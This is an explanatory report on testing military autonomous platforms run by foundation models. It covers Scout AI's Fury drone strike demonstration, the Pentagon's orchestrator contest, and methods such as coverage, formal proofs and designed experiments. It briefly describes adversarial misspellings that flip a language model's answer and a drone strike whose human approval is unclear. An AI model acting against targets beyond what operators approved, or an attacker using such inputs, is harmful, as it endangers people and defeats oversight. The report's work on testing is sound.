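# Testing Military Autonomy Built on Large Language Models and Other Systems Trained on Huge Datasets

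## What is military autonomy, and what changes when a foundation model runs it?

Military autonomy is the capacity of a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or munition to carry out a task without a person steering it the whole time. Testers call such a machine a platform. Armed forces have pursued autonomy for decades, and until recently most of their autonomous platforms acted on rules and physical models that engineers wrote. Some companies now use a foundation model to control the platform instead. A foundation model is a very large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are one kind. Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging it against stated criteria. The practice developed around the older platforms, and nobody has yet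 established how much of it applies to those that run on foundation models.

### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A machine has autonomy when someone delegates a task to it and it performs that task without outside control. AI is one way to achieve this. A survey boat that follows written rules to work through a search pattern can be autonomous without any machine learning. A program that labels photographs for an analyst uses AI but has no autonomy.

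The department counts elaborate rule-based software as AI and treats machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data, as a subset of AI. So a tester learns little from the label "AI". Whether a behaviour came from a written rule or from training matters much more. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training.

The two ideas also call for different measures. Testers can score an AI component by itself, with no particular use in mind, for example by the share of vehicles it labels correctly in a set of photographs. The department calls these measures of performance. For an autonomous system it wants measures of effectiveness, which show whether the whole machine did its job in its mission. A recogniser with excellent scores can sit in a vehicle that fails because the camera shakes, the label arrives half a second late, or the steering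 software handles the label badly.

Military writers describe what the machine takes over as the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed from air combat. For example, a driverless vehicle's camera picks up a dark patch on a dirt track (observe). The software classifies the patch as a ditch rather than a shadow and places it on a map (orient). It then picks a way round (decide) and turns the wheels (act). The turn changes what the camera picks up next, and the loop starts again. With a remote-controlled vehicle, a person does the orienting and deciding. The Department of Defense lists the lack of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge in testing autonomous systems, and says it shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A good driver can make up for a truck's weaknesses, so when there is no driver,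 someone has to find out beforehand what the truck will do on its own.

Developmental testing finds and fixes faults while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing gives the system to real users under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. Programmes traditionally did developmental testing first and operational testing second, but the Department of Defense now wants them to overlap. An Army plan for its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, has elements of both. According to Inside Defense's *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs*, three companies received awards totalling $15.5 million to fit the vehicle with self-driving systems, with tests to follow in May 2026. The programme also includes a six-month stay with an Army unit, which is closer to operational testing, though the Army may classify it differently.

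Results of either kind apply only to the test article, the exact version and configuration that was tested. This rule is easier to apply to a truck than to a learned component, because retraining the component produces a new test article even though nothing on the vehicle looks different.

### Three kinds of autonomy

In model-based autonomy, engineers write down how the platform should behave. ("Model" here means a physical or logical description, not a trained network.) They give the platform equations for how it moves and a state machine, which is a list of modes such as transit, search and return, with the conditions for switching between them. New Atlas, in *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, compares the result to an elaborate if-then-else flowchart. The US Navy's early swarms seem to have worked this way. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with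 a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that the Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and that its LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones. Written rules handle choreography well. If a boat turns the wrong way, an engineer can in principle find the rule, or the conflict between rules, that caused the turn, and testers built their methods on that fact.

Other platforms keep the written rules and add a learned component for one job. In a target recogniser, the standard example, a network takes in a camera image and puts out a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.93", and conventional software does the rest. Off-road driving also suits learned components, because it is very hard to write a rule that tells tall grass from a rock. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has an off-road driving programme called RACER. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes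 RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), DARPA announced in January 2026 that RACER had finished its final operational tests, after demonstrations in which vehicles crossed rough country without GPS or pre-mapped routes. The software combines algorithms, datasets and neural network models. The tester has more to check than with written rules alone, because no one can read a rule for "rock" out of the network. But the network does only one job, so the tester can still show it many images and count the mistakes.

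The newest platforms have a foundation model at the centre. The best-known example is Fury, from the Californian start-up Scout AI. The company sells it as an orchestrator, software that turns a commander's order into tasks for several platforms, and contrasts it with older autonomy built on hand-engineered code and conditional logic (Scout AI, 2026). That contrast applies to only part of the system, because by the company's description Fury leaves each vehicle's flight controllers and existing autonomy software untouched. A drone under Fury's direction still keeps itself level with ordinary control code, so some layers of the system have rules a tester can read, but the layer that gives the orders does not.

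### How the models turn an order into an output

Training a large language model begins with an enormous body of text. Software chops the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network itself is a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Then one exercise repeats, over and over. The software feeds in a stretch of text; the network puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one; the software looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gave to the right answer:

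penalty = −ln p

The penalty is about 1.39 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the penalty, makes those changes, and moves to the next stretch. Training a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens.

In a second stage, developers make the network useful by training it further on examples of instructions with good answers, and often on scores that people or automatic checks assign to its attempts. Nobody writes a rule for how the network should respond to a given order. Its response to "hold position" depends on the combined effect of billions of numbers, none of which represents that order by itself.

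To produce an output, the system runs the same exercise without the correction. The order goes in as tokens, the network produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The longer text then goes back in. The software can either take the most likely token every time or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks less likely tokens. With random draws, small chances of a different token add up over a long text. Suppose a plan runs to 50 tokens and each had a 99% chance of coming out as it did. The chance of getting exactly that plan again is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. Many of the other versions would mean the same thing in different words, but some might not.

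Drones cannot follow instructions written in prose, so developers have the network write in a format that machines accept. Fury outputs JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields, which goes to each vehicle's existing control interface. Testers can use a conventional program to check that every field is present and that the coordinates fall inside a permitted area, but they cannot determine from the format whether the coordinates are those of the truck the commander meant.

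A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs actions for a robot. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* how engineers build one. They start with a vision-language model, which already handles images and text together, and train it further on a large dataset of instructions, camera footage and robot telemetry (records of speed, position, steering and so on), all aligned in time. The model learns to predict what the robot did next from the images and instruction, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In one common design, engineers divide each control value, such as steering, into a few hundred steps and give each step its own token, so the model can output "a little to the left" the same way it outputs a word. Other designs output continuous numbers. In use, the model takes the latest images and outputs an action, the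 robot moves, and the cycle repeats with new images.

Flaherty also reports that Scout AI transcribes its engineers' spoken remarks, matches them in time to video and telemetry, and puts them in a cloud tool where the team can review field tests. Collin Otis, the company's co-founder and technology chief, praised the tool for shortening the cycle of data collection, training and testing. A shorter cycle helps testers find faults sooner, but each cycle also produces a new version of the system, and the previous test results may not apply to it.

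### The Fury demonstration

Scout AI held its demonstration in the hills of central California with one self-driving ground vehicle and, according to TechEBlog's *Scout AI Fury Agentic Battlefield*, two armed drones. A single instruction in plain English started the operation. It was, in substance, to send the vehicle to a point and launch drones against a truck.

In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs retells the event from a WIRED report. A model with more than 100 billion parameters received the order, planned the mission and assigned parts of it to smaller models of around 10 billion parameters, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the drive systems and flight controls. Within minutes the vehicle reached its waypoint and released the drones. One flew at the truck, an unarmed test target,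 and detonated its charge on impact.

According to Sacra's investor-research profile *Scout AI*, the large model runs in a secure cloud or on an on-site computer with no outside network connection, while the small models run on the vehicles so that the vehicles can keep working when the enemy jams the link. Presumably the vehicles then lose the large model's help in revising the plan. If so, Fury works differently without the link, and a tester would have to try it both ways.

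Little of this account comes from anyone but Scout AI. The company released its film on 18 February 2026 and said that it showed real hardware, with no scripted control, computer graphics or manual operation. New Atlas credits Scout AI as its source. Jacobs relies on WIRED, whose account drew in part on an interview with Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock. Neither Jacobs nor New Atlas mentions an independent evaluator on the range. It seems safe to accept that a truck blew up, but we have only the company's word that nobody scripted the run and that the models made the decisions it attributes to them. A film of one success also cannot show how many earlier attempts went wrong, or how often the crew had rehearsed on the same ground. Jacobs reports that Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development before Fury was ready to deploy.

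The accounts also differ on what the human did. In its February release, Scout AI said that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before it acts, and that an operator stays in the loop to supervise. Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike without human intervention in real time. In an April funding announcement, Scout AI (2026) itself described a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". These statements can all be true if a person approved the plan at the start and then only watched. But a commander who approves a plan has not necessarily approved the moment of detonation, and testing one kind of approval gives little evidence about the other.

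Pentagon policy similarly depends on who selects the target. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Department of Defense quotes it, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after someone switches it on, with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Although the order to Fury named a truck, an order in plain English strictly selects only a description, and a network must then match that description to something in the camera's view. This makes no difference if only one truck is on the range, but if there are three on a road, the match is what needs testing.

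The April announcement names an orchestrator called Ox, while the February release named the Fury Orchestrator. Scout AI did not explain in the April announcement how the two relate. Perhaps only the name changed, but anyone wanting to apply the February demonstration to the product on sale ten weeks later would need to know whether that is so.

### The competition for voice-controlled swarms

Five weeks before Scout AI released its film, the Pentagon opened a contest for this kind of software. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards on 13 January. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, partnered with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues the work of Replicator, an earlier effort to acquire drones by the thousand. The organisers wanted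 an orchestrator that works with any maker's vehicles and takes orders by voice, text or touch.

Entries to the competition closed on 25 January, and companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of learning they had been accepted. The work ran in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that failed one dropped out. Nobody could join late, and the best performers could expect contracts straight away. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* gives the planned length as six months, divided into five phases. These were to begin with software development and move on to real-world tests, with target acquisition and finally engagement in the later phases.

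Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes from the guidance to companies, which included sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another order told the craft to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking unless a threat crossed a line named Bravo. The guidance also required the software to work over intermittent links and to give operators a realistic picture of what they could and could not control at a given moment. The second requirement is a good one, because an operator is worse off wrongly believing that a stop command will arrive than knowing that it won't.

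Most of what is public about the entrants comes from unnamed sources. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not verify (Singh, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). OpenAI took part through two defence companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not be used for operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

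The contest was meant to last six months, but as of 19 November 2026, ten months after it began, the department had not named a winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carried the department's announcement of that day, which promised results once the challenge is complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether each one lightened the operator's workload and could bring different unmanned systems together. The evaluators may also have counted how often an orchestrator misunderstood an order or sent a craft to the wrong place, but the department has not published those figures or any other test data from the contest, which is the largest public one for this class of software.

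### Translating, planning and controlling

Public descriptions of swarms are often unclear about what the AI does. In January the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but the contractor, Auterion, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. A tester can't use the description "AI-enabled swarm" without knowing which account is right.

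A foundation model can translate an order into commands, plan a mission, or control a platform. The Decoder reports that defence officials who spoke to Bloomberg wanted generative AI used only to translate orders. OpenAI's role in the contest is reportedly limited to that too. Fury plans missions, and if its onboard models really do issue their own commands to the drive and flight systems, it also controls platforms, at least in part.

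Translating spoken orders into commands is the easiest of these to test. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" has a right answer because it names five boats and one formation. Testers can collect thousands of such orders in different accents and over engine noise, have experienced operators write down the correct command for each, and count how often the software's command differs. Most of this can be done without boats. A test oracle is the rule or person that decides whether a behaviour was correct, and here it is the list of operators' answers. In service, the software can also show the operator the command before any boat moves.

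The order about Line Bravo is harder because it requires a judgement about what counts as a threat. If the model passes that condition on to other software, that software has to make the judgement. If the model makes the judgement itself, it is planning rather than translating. The boundary the officials want can work, but only if designers enforce it, for example by restricting the model's output to a fixed list of commands with exact meanings.

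Two competent officers given the same order, map and drones will produce different plans, and both may be good. Testers therefore can't check a plan against a single correct answer. They have to use a panel of experts or a simulation that plays the plan out, and either can be wrong. There are also more inputs to test, because a good plan depends on terrain, weather, fuel, the enemy and the state of every vehicle as well as on the wording of the order. Human approval helps, but it may not cover every change to a plan. Fury's first plan goes to the commander for approval, but Scout AI also says that the software redirects vehicles in real time as the situation changes, and it does not say whether each revision needs approval. If the link were jammed, revisions could not be sent back to the commander.

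When a model controls a vehicle, its outputs affect its later inputs. A model issuing ten steering commands a second would issue 6,000 in a ten-minute drive, and each one would affect what the camera sees next. A slight drift to the left early on can bring the vehicle to a spot unlike anything in the model's training data, where the next command may be worse. A list of questions and answers can't capture this, so the tester has to run the whole platform or a simulation faithful enough to stand in for it. The Department of Defense says in more general terms that once an AI component joins a platform, the evaluation has to cover the full system, the mission and the people involved. A person can at best watch and override the model, because nobody can review 6,000 commands as they are issued.

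A system that does all of this at once is harder to test than you would expect from its separate parts, because a failure could have started in any of them. If a drone strikes the wrong truck, the planner may have misread the order or sent the right drone to the wrong place, or the onboard model may have matched the description to the wrong vehicle. Without a record of what passed between the parts, the tester can't tell which of these happened.

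How hard a model is to test is a separate question from how much harm its mistakes can do. A translator that turns "hold" into "strike" is as dangerous as a bad planner, and its error rate has to be extremely low when its output goes to armed drones. Testers still have a better chance of measuring that rate for translation than for any other role, because they can check each answer separately against a known correct one.

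## How was model-based autonomy tested, and how far could that testing go?

Nobody can test a platform in every condition it will meet. When engineers have written the rules for its behaviour, though, testers can find out why it does what it does and use that to predict what it will do in untested conditions. Tate (2019) explains in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that testers therefore care about why a system behaved correctly as well as whether it did. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the Pentagon and whose staff wrote several papers on testing autonomy between 2018 and 2020.

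A pressure-triggered landmine is about the simplest example of an autonomous system. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, count it as autonomous because it goes off without an operator. It senses only pressure, so testers know without trials that it can't tell a valid target from an invalid one. For a sentry robot that shoots at enemies who come too close, a tester would first have to find out how it identifies an enemy.

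Testers need more steps to reach that kind of conclusion about a drone. One example is a survey drone that has to stay inside a boundary (the numbers here are illustrative).

### Requirements, code and coverage

The chain starts with a written requirement that the drone shall not cross the boundary at any ground speed up to 20 metres per second, in winds up to 10 metres per second. A tester can test this because it specifies what to measure and under what conditions. "The drone shall fly safely near the boundary" would leave people arguing about what counts as safe. The requirement is usually also contractual. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes developmental testing as a check on technical specifications and contractual requirements, from single components to integrated hardware and software.

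Engineers then split the requirement into smaller ones, such as when the drone must brake and how hard. They link each of these to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise that code. This helps them find requirements that someone forgot to implement, as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Tracing also lets testers make a first inference about untested conditions. If the boundary behaviour comes from forty known lines that take no input from the camera, testers don't have to repeat the boundary tests in every kind of light.

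The code in this example is a small state machine:

| Mode | What the drone does | When it changes mode |
|---|---|---|
| SURVEY | Flies its search pattern | To BRAKE when the measured distance to the boundary is 70 m or less, or when the battery runs low |
| BRAKE | Slows as hard as it can | Once it has stopped: to LAND if the battery is low, otherwise to RETURN |
| RETURN | Flies towards the middle of the area | To SURVEY once it is 100 m from the boundary; to BRAKE if the battery runs low |
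| LAND | Holds its position and descends | Never |

The 70 metres come from a formula in school physics:

D = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the top speed, t is the longest delay before the drone starts to slow, a is the weakest braking the engineers expect and e is the largest error in the measured distance. If v is 20 metres per second, t is half a second, a is 4 metres per second squared and e is 10 metres, the drone covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 50 while it slows. The engineers add 10 metres for the error and get 70 metres.

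Next, testers measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. The loosest standard requires only that every line run at least once. A stricter one requires every decision to go both ways, and the strictest of the three requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision to leave SURVEY has two conditions, so three tests are enough to meet the strictest standard: neither condition true, only the distance condition true, and only the battery condition true. If a decision joined ten conditions with "or", eleven tests would be enough, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

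Full coverage means that every part of the code has run at least once before the system enters service, but it is weak evidence that the code is right. Suppose a programmer typed 7 instead of 70. Tests at 200 metres and 5 metres would exercise both outcomes of the decision and pass, yet the drone would still cross the boundary at speed. Testers therefore also try values at and just either side of each threshold, in this case 69, 70 and 71 metres. They can do this because they can read the threshold in the code.

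### Proving a property

For the most critical parts, engineers can go further and use formal verification, which means proving that the software has a certain property. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) gives the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. For the survey drone, engineers would need to prove that it is never in SURVEY once a check has found it 70 metres or less from the boundary, and that it never leaves BRAKE while it is moving.

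One way to prove them is with a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of modes and events the state machine allows. If an earlier draft had sent the drone to LAND from any mode as soon as the battery ran low, the model checker would have found a sequence that breaks the second property. In that sequence, the drone reaches the 70-metre line at full speed and starts to brake, the battery runs low a second later, and the switch to LAND ends the braking, so the drone coasts over the boundary as it descends. Test flights would reveal this fault only if the battery ran low during the five seconds or so of braking, and testers could easily fly for months without that happening. In the corrected version, the drone has to stop before it lands.

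A proof is the strongest inference in the chain because it covers every sequence of events, tested or not. But the proof that the drone stays inside assumes that it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, that the delay is no more than half a second, and that the position error stays under 10 metres. Only physical evidence can show whether those assumptions are true. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

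Haugh and colleagues list other limits. The techniques work only up to a certain size of software, they can't establish every property a tester cares about, and any change to the software may invalidate the proof. The last limit is easier to manage when engineers have a list of modes. Four modes allow 12 possible switches from one mode to another, and a fifth mode adds eight more, which testers can check one at a time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relied on such a list. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) quotes a version that required testers to identify "any new operating states and changes in the state transition matrix" after a software change, and then test each new or revised state.

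### From simulation to flight

Engineers next build a simulation from equations that describe the wind and the drone's mass, thrust and drag. They validate it by checking it against measurements from real flights, and can then simulate thousands of approaches to the boundary with different gusts and loads. Within the range where the simulation and flights agree, testers can use it to infer what would happen in combinations of wind and load that are too dangerous or expensive to fly. Outside that range, the inference quickly becomes less reliable. A simulation validated in winds of up to 10 metres per second may be badly wrong at 20, where the motors could run out of thrust.

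Tate and Sparrow compare this kind of engineering to building a bridge. Before a bridge is built, its engineers know how much load it will carry. They test the finished bridge mainly to confirm that the builders followed the design. With a good design theory, they also know what the bridge will not do, which is much harder to learn from trials.

Then come the flights. Testers begin well inside the operating envelope, the set of conditions within which the drone has clearance to operate, and widen it in small steps. At first they place the boundary in the middle of an empty range, so that nothing happens if the drone overshoots. Suppose the drone takes 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 34.5 metres from 15. The formula, without the allowance for position error, has two unknowns, the delay and the braking, and two measurements are enough to solve for them:

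10t + 50/a = 17

15t + 112.5/a = 34.5

The solution is a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of about 4.17 metres per second squared. Before flying the drone at 20 metres per second, the testers use these values to predict that it will need 58 metres to stop from that speed. If it stops in about that distance, they have good reason to trust the formula, but if it takes 75 metres, they stop testing and find out why.

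The formula also lets a few flights support a claim about all the speeds in between. Nobody has flown at 17 metres per second, but the formula gives a stopping distance of about 43 metres. The drone has the same mass and motors at 17 as at 15 and 20, and no physical process would make it suddenly need 80 metres. Real measurements vary, so testers would repeat each flight several times. Porter and colleagues describe the same practice for aircraft. Engineers can use aerodynamics to predict the edges of the flight envelope, so they test near those edges and infer that the aircraft is safe inside the envelope and will fail outside it.

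Unlike the physics, the software can change abruptly from one response to another. The drone continues its survey at 71 metres and brakes at 70. This barely weakens the inference, because testers know from the code where the change occurs and can fly the drone on both sides of it.

Testers choose the remaining flights to test the assumptions under the hardest conditions. They fly the drone straight at the boundary at full speed, with the strongest tailwind and the heaviest load, because that should give the longest stopping distance. They fly it into a corner, where it approaches two sides at once, and along a side at a shallow angle, where the measured distance may fluctuate around 70 metres. They also simulate a low battery during braking, to check that the real drone behaves as the proof requires.

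### Choosing conditions when there are too many

Even this drone could face more combinations of conditions than anyone could test in flight. If ten factors matter, including wind, load, temperature and angle of approach, and testers try each at five levels, there are 5 to the 10th power, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one in a single ten-minute flight would take about 186 years of continuous flying.

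Testers cut the number of flights with a designed experiment, a plan that uses a small set of combinations chosen for what their results show about the rest. One kind of plan includes every pair of levels at least once. Wind and load have 25 pairs of levels between them, and each flight covers only one of those pairs, so the plan needs at least 25 flights. The total can stay that low because each flight also covers a pair for wind and temperature, another for load and angle, and so on through all 45 pairs of factors. By the same reasoning, a plan that includes every triple of levels needs at least 125 flights.

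These are minimums, and the real numbers for ten factors are somewhat higher. In a 25-flight plan, each pair of levels could appear only once, so no two flights could share more than one level. That is possible with at most six factors.

Such plans rest on the assumption that failures come from a few factors interacting. A pairwise plan will include the conditions for any fault that needs only a certain wind and a certain load. If a fault needs particular levels of four factors at once, the plan would probably miss it, because those four factors have 625 combinations and 125 flights can include at most a fifth of them.

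Other designed experiments fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate performance between the test points, as the braking flights did with a single factor. Tate and Sparrow write that this works only if testers know which factors matter, there aren't too many of them, and performance changes smoothly between the test points. Testers also have to know beforehand where performance is likely to change fast. A car tyre meets these conditions because engineers know from physics how it behaves on wet roads and on bends. The survey drone meets them too, since its code lists everything that can make it brake and the rest is known from physics.

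### What testers already found hard

More ambitious autonomous systems don't meet those conditions, and the institute's analysts were saying so before anyone proposed putting a large language model in charge of a drone. They began with the requirements. Haugh and colleagues wrote that specifications for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because the people who write them work by analogy with humans. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) show in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* what this analogy can leave out. An army doesn't need to test whether an 18-year-old can walk on sand, snow and asphalt, but it needs evidence that a machine can cross them.

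The missing requirements are often about what the machine must not do. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a rifle, whose safety certificate covers the risk that it explodes in the user's face but not the risk that a soldier fires it at friendly troops. Armies deal with that second risk by screening and training soldiers. When a machine does the aiming, its designers have to deal with that risk, and someone has to produce evidence that the machine will almost never fire on friendly troops. No number of accurate shots can prove that a machine will never hit a civilian, even though one is enough to show that a marksman can hit a target.

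Tate listed testable requirements as a research priority in 2019. In 2025, the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems still described requirements as often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. Some of these problems have nothing to do with software. Figueiredo and Biggs (2019), of the British defence company QinetiQ, say it is hard to turn users' needs into system requirements and operational tests when those needs keep changing.

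There were also too many conditions to test. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) gives anti-lock brakes as the easy case, because they compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. As designers add sensors and let the software control more of the vehicle, the combinations of inputs, memory contents and possible actions multiply until nobody can test them all, a problem analysts call state-space explosion. Random sampling doesn't solve it, because testers would need to know how often each situation will arise in service to draw a fair sample, and they generally don't. Sampling is even less reliable against an enemy who looks for the rare situations.

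Sparrow and colleagues also note that the armed forces have long accepted systems they couldn't fully test. Weapons that contain explosives enter service after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or in some cases one in ten million. People accept the figure because they understand the mechanism, not because anyone runs enough trials to measure a rate that low.

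Testers must also judge whether a system's decisions were good. Porter and colleagues consider an autopilot easy to judge, because a tester can see whether it held its speed and altitude. A machine that sets its own intermediate goals or interprets what its sensors pick up is harder to judge, and working out what went wrong is harder still. Tate and Sparrow describe a system that sometimes fails to warn its crew of a threat. The sensors may have missed the threat, or the software may have misidentified it, classed it as unimportant or decided not to report it, and an outside observer cannot tell which happened. Lutz, Damico and colleagues, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, judged the usual test methods and infrastructure inadequate for measuring the behaviour of aircraft controlled by an onboard autonomy system.

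The analysts argued mostly from engineering experience, so they gave little data on how often such problems spoiled a test. One anecdote from Porter and colleagues suggests that programmes were slow to recognise these problems. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, though the center itself had counted several hundred that did. Budgets or politics may explain some of the missing replies.

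### Which difficulties are new

No complex system has ever been tested completely, so it would be unfair to hold foundation models to that standard. Vague requirements, too many conditions and disputes over what counts as a good decision also affect software that engineers wrote line by line. Porter and colleagues warn that even fully readable rules soon become too numerous for a person to check whether they cover every situation. A large rule-based planner could be very hard to test for that reason alone.

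Haugh and colleagues say that in traditional software the logic of the algorithm explained its behaviour, though people found it harder to follow as systems grew. A trained network has no such readable logic. This affects most of the chain, because without readable rules testers have no threshold to test on both sides and no list of inputs they can ignore. The problem predates foundation models, since Haugh and colleagues were writing about much smaller networks.

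Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to find the edge of the road. Where it trains, the ground usually rises at the edge, at a kerb or a bank, so the car learns to look for a rise. It passes every test on roads like those, but on a road beside a cliff it detects no rise and drives off the edge. The car always applied the same rule, but the testers thought it was using a different one. If engineers had written the rule, the testers could have read in the code that it depended on height.

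## Why is it hard to specify and cover what a foundation model will do?

The car that drove off the cliff had a job that fits in one sentence, which was to stay on the road. An orchestrator's job is harder to specify because it has to carry out whatever a commander orders, in whatever words the commander uses. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for that, and without one, testers have trouble saying what to test, how much of it they have tested and whether the system passed.

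### Requirements without code

Engineers struggle to write requirements even for simple autonomous machines. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that should avoid the objects around it while it picks up a tool. Teams without expertise in autonomy often write too much. They may require that the arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool", which is a contradiction because the tool is an object, or they may list the objects to avoid and omit one that somebody later puts on the bench. Other teams delete the behaviour as untestable and keep only a broad statement that gives the designer little to work from. Part of the trouble is that a concept of operations, the document that explains how a force will use a system, traditionally leaves out whatever people can work out for themselves. The designers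 of an autonomous machine need those details in writing.

Developers of foundation models supply examples in training, and then a prompt, instead of writing down everything the model should do. The prompt is text that the model receives before the order, and it describes the model's role, its vehicles and the rules it should follow. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably fill in much of what a concept of operations leaves out. For example, an engineer who wants it to fetch a wrench from a crowded bench may not need to list the other objects. This advantage is probably a large part of why anyone wants such a model on a drone.

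Giving a model instructions in plain language makes the tester's job harder. A prompt might include the sentence "Avoid unnecessary risk to civilians." For the survey drone, engineers turned "stay inside the boundary" into a distance, a braking rate and a few lines of code that a tester could find. For the prompt, no engineer has decided how much risk is unnecessary. The model's response depends on its training and on the rest of the prompt, and the developer generally can't point to the part responsible. A tester can still write a precise requirement, such as no weapon release with a person within 100 metres, and test the system against that. This is sensible, but it tests only the tester's interpretation of the sentence. Like the car at the cliff, the model may have learned a different rule that happens to pass every test.

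Reading the software doesn't help much either, because the same lines of arithmetic run whether the output is "hold position" or "strike". The department says that direct evaluation of a learned algorithm can be impossible, because the patterns it uses depend on the training data as well as on the design and the code. Its example is a driverless vehicle that stops at stop signs but may be responding to a certain shade of red. A tester could check for this by parking a red van by the road, but only after suspecting the problem. The risks the department lists for such black boxes include unknown performance in untested situations and a poor understanding of the limits of the operating envelope. Testers who don't know those limits can't test near them the way aircraft testers do.

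### Coverage of images and language

The conditions around an autonomous system can vary in many ways. For weather alone, the department lists temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, rain, wind, sun angle, visibility and other factors. It also lists terrain, background clutter, enemy actions, and the number and roles of friendly forces. It estimates that the combinations could easily run into the billions or trillions. It doesn't show a calculation, but the estimate is plausible because twelve factors with ten levels each give a trillion combinations. By comparison, the survey drone's ten factors gave about ten million.

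For a drone that steers by camera, even a count in the trillions is too low. Unlike the survey drone's boundary code, a network that takes in images is exposed to all the conditions at once, and to things nobody would think to list, such as a smear on the lens. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are static that no one needs to test. But nobody has a usable description of the images a drone might really meet, so a tester can't say what share of them a test set has sampled. Orders given in free language raise the same difficulty.

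A large number of possible inputs wouldn't by itself make testing impractical. A few braking flights were enough for the survey drone because nearby speeds gave similar stopping distances. Testers can't count on similar inputs giving similar results with a trained network. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent". The second misspelling is an adversarial attack, in which a program searches for changes that make a model fail, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary typing errors would do the same. But a tester couldn't have told by looking at the two misspellings which one would change the answer. The equivalent would be a survey drone that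 braked at 68 and 70 metres but not at 69.

An enemy has good reason to look for such inputs. The department warns that small, clever changes can easily disrupt or deceive learned components, and that an autonomous system may have no operator to notice that something looks wrong.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage gives almost no information about a network, because a handful of inputs runs all of the code. Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of several networks. Those inputs exercised 100% of the code, yet they activated fewer than 34% of the neurons, the small calculating units that make up a network. So the researchers proposed counting neurons. A tester picks a threshold and treats a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one test input:

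neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of all neurons

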